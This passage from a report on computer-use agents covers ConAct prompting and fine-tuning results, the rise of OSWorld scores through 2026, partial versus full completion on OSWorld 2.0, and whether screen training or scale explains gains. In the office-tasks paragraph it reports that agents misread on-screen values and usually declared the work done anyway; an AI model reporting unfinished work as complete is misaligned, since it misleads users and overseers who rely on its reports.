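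|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 20.0 | 12.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 12.5 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct | 23.4 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | 5.0 | 40.0 |

Only the last model, the Thinking version, improved. Size cannot explain this, because the Instruct version is just as large. The Thinking version reasons at length before it answers, and the extra bookkeeping may require that.

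However, the jump from 5% to 40% overstates the improvement. It comes from a subset of 40 tasks, of which the baseline solved two. On all 128 tasks, the same model went from 24.2% to 37.5%. The Instruct row also seems to come from the full set, since a score of 23.4% is not possible on 40 tasks.

Liu and colleagues also taught the method to a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, by fine-tuning. They had the Thinking model attempt 5,293 practice tasks with the ConAct prompt, kept 2,956 successful attempts, discarded the unreasonable steps and trained the smaller model on the remaining steps. Its first-attempt score on MemGUI-Bench rose from 9.4% to 23.4%, with most of the gain on medium and hard tasks. The practice tasks were variations on the benchmark's 128 tasks, so MobileWorld, which has different apps, is a fairer test. The score there rose from 9.4% to 17.9%.

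On MemGUI-Bench, the trained 8B model beat five of seven prompted agents that ran on the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. One of the five was AppAgent, which completed 4 of the 128 tasks at the first attempt. M3A completed 42 and the trained model 30, so a strong general model with the right prompt could still outperform a model trained on screens.

With the Thinking model, ConAct cut the number of failed attempts on the 40 tasks from 99 to 58, almost entirely by reducing invented facts and lost progress. Failures from missing knowledge or a misunderstood request were about as common as before.

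### OSWorld from 14.9% to 93.5%

Meanwhile, the large AI companies trained their general models to operate computers. Anthropic's computer-use model scored 14.9% on OSWorld at its 2024 launch, and OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent scored 38.1% at its launch in 2025 (*Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use*). By June 2026, R&D World (2026) listed much higher scores on OSWorld-Verified. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results, lists the best single model in August.

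| | Benchmark | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, best at the benchmark's release (2024) | OSWorld | 12.2% |
| Anthropic's computer-use model (2024) | OSWorld | 14.9% |
| OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent (2025) | OSWorld | 38.1% |
| GPT-5.5 (June 2026) | OSWorld-Verified | 78.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | OSWorld-Verified | 85.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 (August 2026) | OSWorld-Verified | 86.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 in the openJiuwen scaffold (November 2026) | OSWorld-Verified | 93.5% |
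| People | OSWorld | 72.4% |

Models have therefore passed the human baseline, which beginners set on the original version of the tasks. Someone who works in LibreOffice every day would presumably do better.

Scores on the original OSWorld have little room left to rise, so attention has moved to OSWorld 2.0, whose tasks are much longer. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) lists GPT-5.5 at 46.7% with a limit of 150 steps. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports 72.6% for that model, at about 40 minutes per task, and 65.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at about 75 minutes. The highest score listed by Steel.dev, which collects reported results, is 77.9% for Claude Fable 5.1, although Anthropic changed some tasks and the grading for that run.

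These scores include partial credit. Claude Fable 5.1 fully completed only 41.7% of the tasks. Simular's agent Sai scored 73.0% with partial credit but fully completed 28.3%. A user who asks for a finished expense report will care more about the full completion rate.

OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports better computer use, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports better vision.

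Some of the old errors remain. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) breaks more than 300 desktop tasks into over 2,800 subgoals to see where agents go wrong. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on it, against 83.4% on OSWorld, and common failures across models included misplaced clicks and actions that served no subgoal. Misplaced clicks have nearly disappeared on simpler work. *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that three models scored 98% on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, working only from screenshots. They lost most of the remaining points by misreading values on the screen, and usually reported the work as done anyway.

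### Practice on screens or general ability?

Native agents, which are trained on screens, need fewer hand-written examples and rules than prompted agents, and no numbered boxes to click on. But they still depend on a base model, because their training starts from its weights. HAR-GUI-3B and the 8B MemGUI model also depend on a larger teacher model that wrote their training data. Training did not remove sensitivity to instructions either, since GUI-Owl and UI-TARS both did worse with step-by-step directions than with brief requests.

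For the leading models, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from training on screens. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4 With Native Computer-Use Capabilities* describes a general model that operates software directly, so the distinction between a base model and a native GUI agent no longer applies. Mia Glaese, a research vice president at OpenAI, told reporters at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that the company had once been "sort of aspirationally training for computer use" (Fortune, 2026). But Astra also came from OpenAI's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Scale and screen training increased together, so their effects cannot be separated using benchmark scores.

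Small models offer a partial answer. On MobileWorld, Liu and colleagues list the general Qwen3-VL models beside MAI-UI, a family of native agents in matching sizes that appears to build on them:

| Size | Qwen3-VL (Instruct) | MAI-UI |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | 9.4% | 27.5% |
| 32B | 11.9% | 36.2% |
| 235B | 12.8% | 39.7% |

Training the small model on screens added 18.1 points, while making the general model about thirty times larger added 3.4. Size and training also seem to reinforce each other, since the largest model gained 26.9 points from its training. Three things weaken the case that screen training matters most. First, MAI-UI and MobileWorld have several authors in common, so the training may suit the test. Second, the "general" models also had some screen training, as Wang and colleagues credit the previous generation, Qwen2.5-VL, with specialised pre-training on interfaces. Third, the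 general model did better on MemGUI-Bench, where Qwen3-VL-32B completed 20.3% of tasks at the first attempt and the native GUI-Owl-1.5-32B completed 10.9%. Screen training seems to help more with operating an app than with remembering what was in it.

To answer this cleanly, a developer would take several general models of different strength, *g*, and give each a varying amount of screen training, *d*, starting from none. Every model would attempt the same tasks in the same scaffold. If *S*(*g*, *d*) is the score, the gain from screen training is *S*(*g*, *d*) − *S*(*g*, 0), and comparing this gain across *g* would show whether stronger models need less screen training or gain more from it. Only the companies that train the leading models can do this at full scale, and they would have to keep screenshots and recorded clicks out of the *d* = 0 versions from the beginning. The test apps should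 be built after training ended, so that a model that has only memorised where LibreOffice's menus are would fail on them.

Outsiders can run an easier test by giving a model the same task twice, once through the screen and once through code. If it succeeds only with code, it understood the task but lacked skill with the interface. If it fails both ways, more practice with the interface is unlikely to help. On Artificial Analysis's office tasks, the top models scored only two to three points higher with code. On OSWorld 2.0, shell access helped the weakest models in Zhou and colleagues' experiments far more than it helped Claude Opus 5. By this test, the weaker models still lack much of the skill needed to use screens, while most of Claude Opus 5's errors have some other cause.
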